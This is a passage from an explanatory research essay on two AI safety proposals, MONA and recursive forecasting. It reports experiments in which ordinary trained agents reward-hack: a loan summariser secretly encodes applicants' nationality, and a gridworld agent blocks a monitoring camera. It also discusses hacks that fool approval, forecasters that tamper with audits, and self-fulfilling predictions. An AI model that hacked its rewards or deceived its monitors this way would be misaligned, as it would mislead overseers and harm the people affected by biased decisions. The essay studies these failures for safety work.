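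MONA reached roughly this ceiling in its five runs. Ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply and MONA's did not. The ordinary model had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others.

A further check suggests that the ordinary model's influence on its own later choice developed over the course of training. Early on, its summaries worked nearly as well when a frozen model made the decision. Later, they worked much better when the trained model made it, so by then the hack depended on the two steps working together.

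In the third test, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 4×4 grid is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in adds 1 to the return, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Suppose the honest route takes three steps and this hack takes ten. The hack returns 2 − 0.10 = 1.90, compared with 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 for the honest route. The approval comes from a policy that pushes in only one box, and under that policy a step towards blocking the camera only wastes time.

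*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyses the data that DeepMind released from its neural-network runs. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives as well as which actions it happens to try.

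They also let the agent add up rewards over more than one step. With long horizons, the hacking returned. Very short horizons failed when the approval was noisy, but Lindner told Filan that roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked. A shorter horizon is not always safer, nor a longer one always more capable. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one or three steps ahead takes the first path, which has the higher total, but one that looks two steps ahead takes the second.

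### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could try to improve the approval by checking what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They had a frozen model finish the episode and used its result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, because the frozen model responded to that tone. For this reason, they rule out step scores based on completions, such as Math-Shepherd's.

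They list six ways to produce approval, from the safest to ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Source of the approval | How a hack can earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The overseer misjudges the step |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The overseer expects a good result but misses how it comes about |
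| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders foresee the reward from a hidden trick |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The step nudges the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The hack works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | The hack works |

The main language-model experiments used the second kind. Filan said it can fail when an overseer foresees that a step will lead to high reward but not the bad way of getting it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve the step for that reason, and one who sees the whole hack will reject it. Lindner thought such partial foresight unlikely in a person thinking a plan through, but conceded that a prediction market could produce it.

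MONA allows whatever influence on other people the overseer wants, and the overseer doesn't have to be fooled into wanting it. In the telephone seller example, a sales manager who cares only about sales and expects flattery to work would approve of it.

A developer could also reintroduce selection for outcomes by choosing among trained agents. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, population-based training made learners cooperate even though each had a discount factor of zero. Keeping the MONA agents with the best final results might similarly favour hacks, but none of MONA's experiments test this.

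### What the overseer can't foresee

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies if the overseer can't see why they are good. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn.

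Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, because the commentators and Lee took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur's value function, to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner liked the idea and thought the program might still become clearly superhuman, since people can judge moves they would never have found. The experiment would be a good way to study fixed planners, because it would replace a value learned from the agent's own play with one that stays fixed during training.

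In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still detect and patch. Lindner recommended making each step as long as possible without letting the model do catastrophic harm within it. MONA offers no protection against a hack that fits into a single step, such as a program that lists the expected answer to each test. Lindner also pointed out that training a chatbot on human ratings of single responses is already much like MONA.

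Heath's follow-up tests learned approval. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best run he reports had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each setting once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

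### Forecasting the next forecast

Recursive forecasting starts from a model that is already myopic, meaning it cares only about reward it will receive soon after answering. Such a model has no incentive to forecast an election three months away accurately, and does better by writing something that impresses whoever grades it now. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026) proposed asking the model to predict its own next prediction, so that it can receive a reward for accuracy within a month. A commenter on *Higher-order forecasts* had earlier suggested a similar chain for prediction markets about events decades away.

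The table follows Arun's election example, with invented forecasts of one candidate's chances.

| Date | The model predicts | Forecast | Training target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | its September forecast | 55% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 7 September | its October forecast | 60% | 64% | 0.04 |
| 7 October | the election result | 64% | 100% (the candidate wins) | 0.36 |

This matches the temporal-difference update from the first section. August is the state *s* and September is *s′*. There is no reward in between and no discount, so the error is $V(s') - V(s)$. Only the last forecast has the real result as its target. The two methods differ mainly in purpose. Temporal-difference learning teaches a program to estimate values, whereas Arun mainly wants to give a capable model a reason to report what it can already work out. The developers would explain the scheme to the model, and Arun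 hopes it might work fairly well even before any training.

An honest forecast is the best strategy if the later forecasts are honest too. Suppose that in August the model estimates that the September polls are equally likely to move its forecast to 70% or to 40%. If its reward falls with the squared difference between its August and September forecasts, its best answer is the average, 55%, which is also its current estimate of the candidate's chances. The October forecast is scored against the result, which creates an incentive to be accurate in September and therefore in August.

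A shared bias can grow along the chain. Suppose a preference for optimistic answers adds two percentage points to the model's estimate of each next target. If the candidate's real chance is 60%, the October forecast is 62%, the September forecast 64% and the August forecast 66%. Arun notes that the bias grows linearly like this under a squared-error score, but exponentially under a logarithmic one. On average, though, each forecast is two points above its target, so training can detect and reduce the bias at every step.

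### Conditions for a sound chain

The final truth has to be sound, because otherwise the forecasts could agree with one another and still be arbitrary. In one failure Arun considers, AI systems take control of the rewards before the question resolves, so a forecaster would try to please them. In the other, the measurement is a poor stand-in for the truth. For example, if developers ask which auditing method will work best and test the methods on specially built models, the forecaster has an incentive to pick one that works on those models but misses real misalignment. Arun therefore recommends the scheme mainly for questions that will resolve well before any such takeover.

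The developers also shouldn't train another system to obtain favorable forecasts. A system rewarded for a low forecast probability of failing an audit could learn to tamper with the audit. The forecaster also has to expect that the promised rewards will arrive. If it thinks it is only being tested, it may go back to writing whatever looks good.

The remaining condition is that the forecast doesn't substantially affect the outcome. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a forecaster whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. The forecaster predicts that they will speed up, so each company speeds up, and the forecast comes true.

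### A self-fulfilling forecast with no error to correct

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that shows why training wouldn't catch this. A newspaper publishes the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability of a run is then

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

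Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. In an extended version of this example, a chain of forecasts comes before the published one, and readers see only the published forecast, from October.

| August | September | October | Runs that follow | Average error at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% of cases | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% of cases | 0 |

The August and September forecasts match their targets exactly. The October forecast is right on average, and its average squared error is 0.09 in both rows. Training therefore has nothing to correct in either chain, although in one of them the forecaster has probably caused the bank to fail.

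Training can create such a forecast. If the October forecast is 65%, runs follow about 66% of the time. Correcting this error raises the forecast slightly, and repeated corrections take it to 90%. A forecast that starts at 55% instead falls to 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent leads to such fixed points or close to them.

A forecaster that took its own influence into account when optimising its score would behave worse. In this example, it would score best by announcing that a run is certain. Runs would then follow in 94.6% of cases, and the average squared error would drop to 0.054 because readers had become more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring forecast is generally not an honest one. If a question has two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design scores that make the highest-scoring forecast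 as close to honest as they like, but this is impossible with more outcomes. Even a score that rewarded honesty would give the forecaster no reason to prefer a forecast of 10% to one of 90%.

The temporal-difference update treats its target as given, so it should end at a fixed point. If the developers instead trained the model by reinforcement learning on the score after readers had reacted, it could learn to announce the certain run. Arun refers to both rewards and prediction errors in the proposal, so the choice of training method would matter.

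Waiting for the real result instead of using a chain wouldn't help either, since both chains in the table already match that result. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, also warn that accurate predictions can do harm in this way.

### Would an LCDT forecaster help?

Arun mentions two remedies from Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Developers could ask for a forecast about a world without recursive forecasters, or use an LCDT-type model that ignores how its predictions affect other agents. Arun says that these remedies "have their own problems" and would need some modification, without working out how. (*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters instead.)

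The bank example suggests one problem. Suppose the action prior, which LCDT uses to fill in the cut link, assigns a 75% probability to a forecast of 10% and a 25% probability to a forecast of 90%. The model then puts the chance of a run at 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%, whatever it publishes. It has no incentive to frighten readers, but after a forecast of 30% the real frequency is 24.6%. Ordinary training on real results would keep lowering the forecast until it reached 10%, where it is again self-fulfilling. As with edited leaf values, the developers would have to stop real outcomes from correcting the model, even though those outcomes were supposed to keep the chain's forecasts accurate.

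Arun reports no experiments, and nobody seems to have tested the full chain since. The nearest results come from ordinary forecasting. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a language model with a score computed after the real outcome is known, much as AlphaZero trains on the final result of a game. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecaster on several dates before each event instead of one, which lowered its error score from 0.668 to 0.626. The error fell by 0.072 for forecasts more than 14 days ahead and by 0.017 for those within three days. Training on several dates evidently helps with distant forecasts, but this doesn't show that a model's own next forecast is a good training target.

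### What each proposal gives up

MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance, and it requires someone to judge every step. In return, an overseer who ignores outcomes can keep the agent's later choices out of its training signal. Recursive forecasting doesn't require such foresight, because forecasts are scored against later forecasts and the final result. But it is reliable only when nobody acts on the forecasts in a way that changes the answer, which excludes many of the questions people most want to ask.

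Using a recursive forecast as MONA's approval would break the main rule of each proposal, even though it would give the overseer a far-sighted estimate for every step. The agent would be optimising against the forecast, and the forecast would depend on outcomes that the agent can influence.
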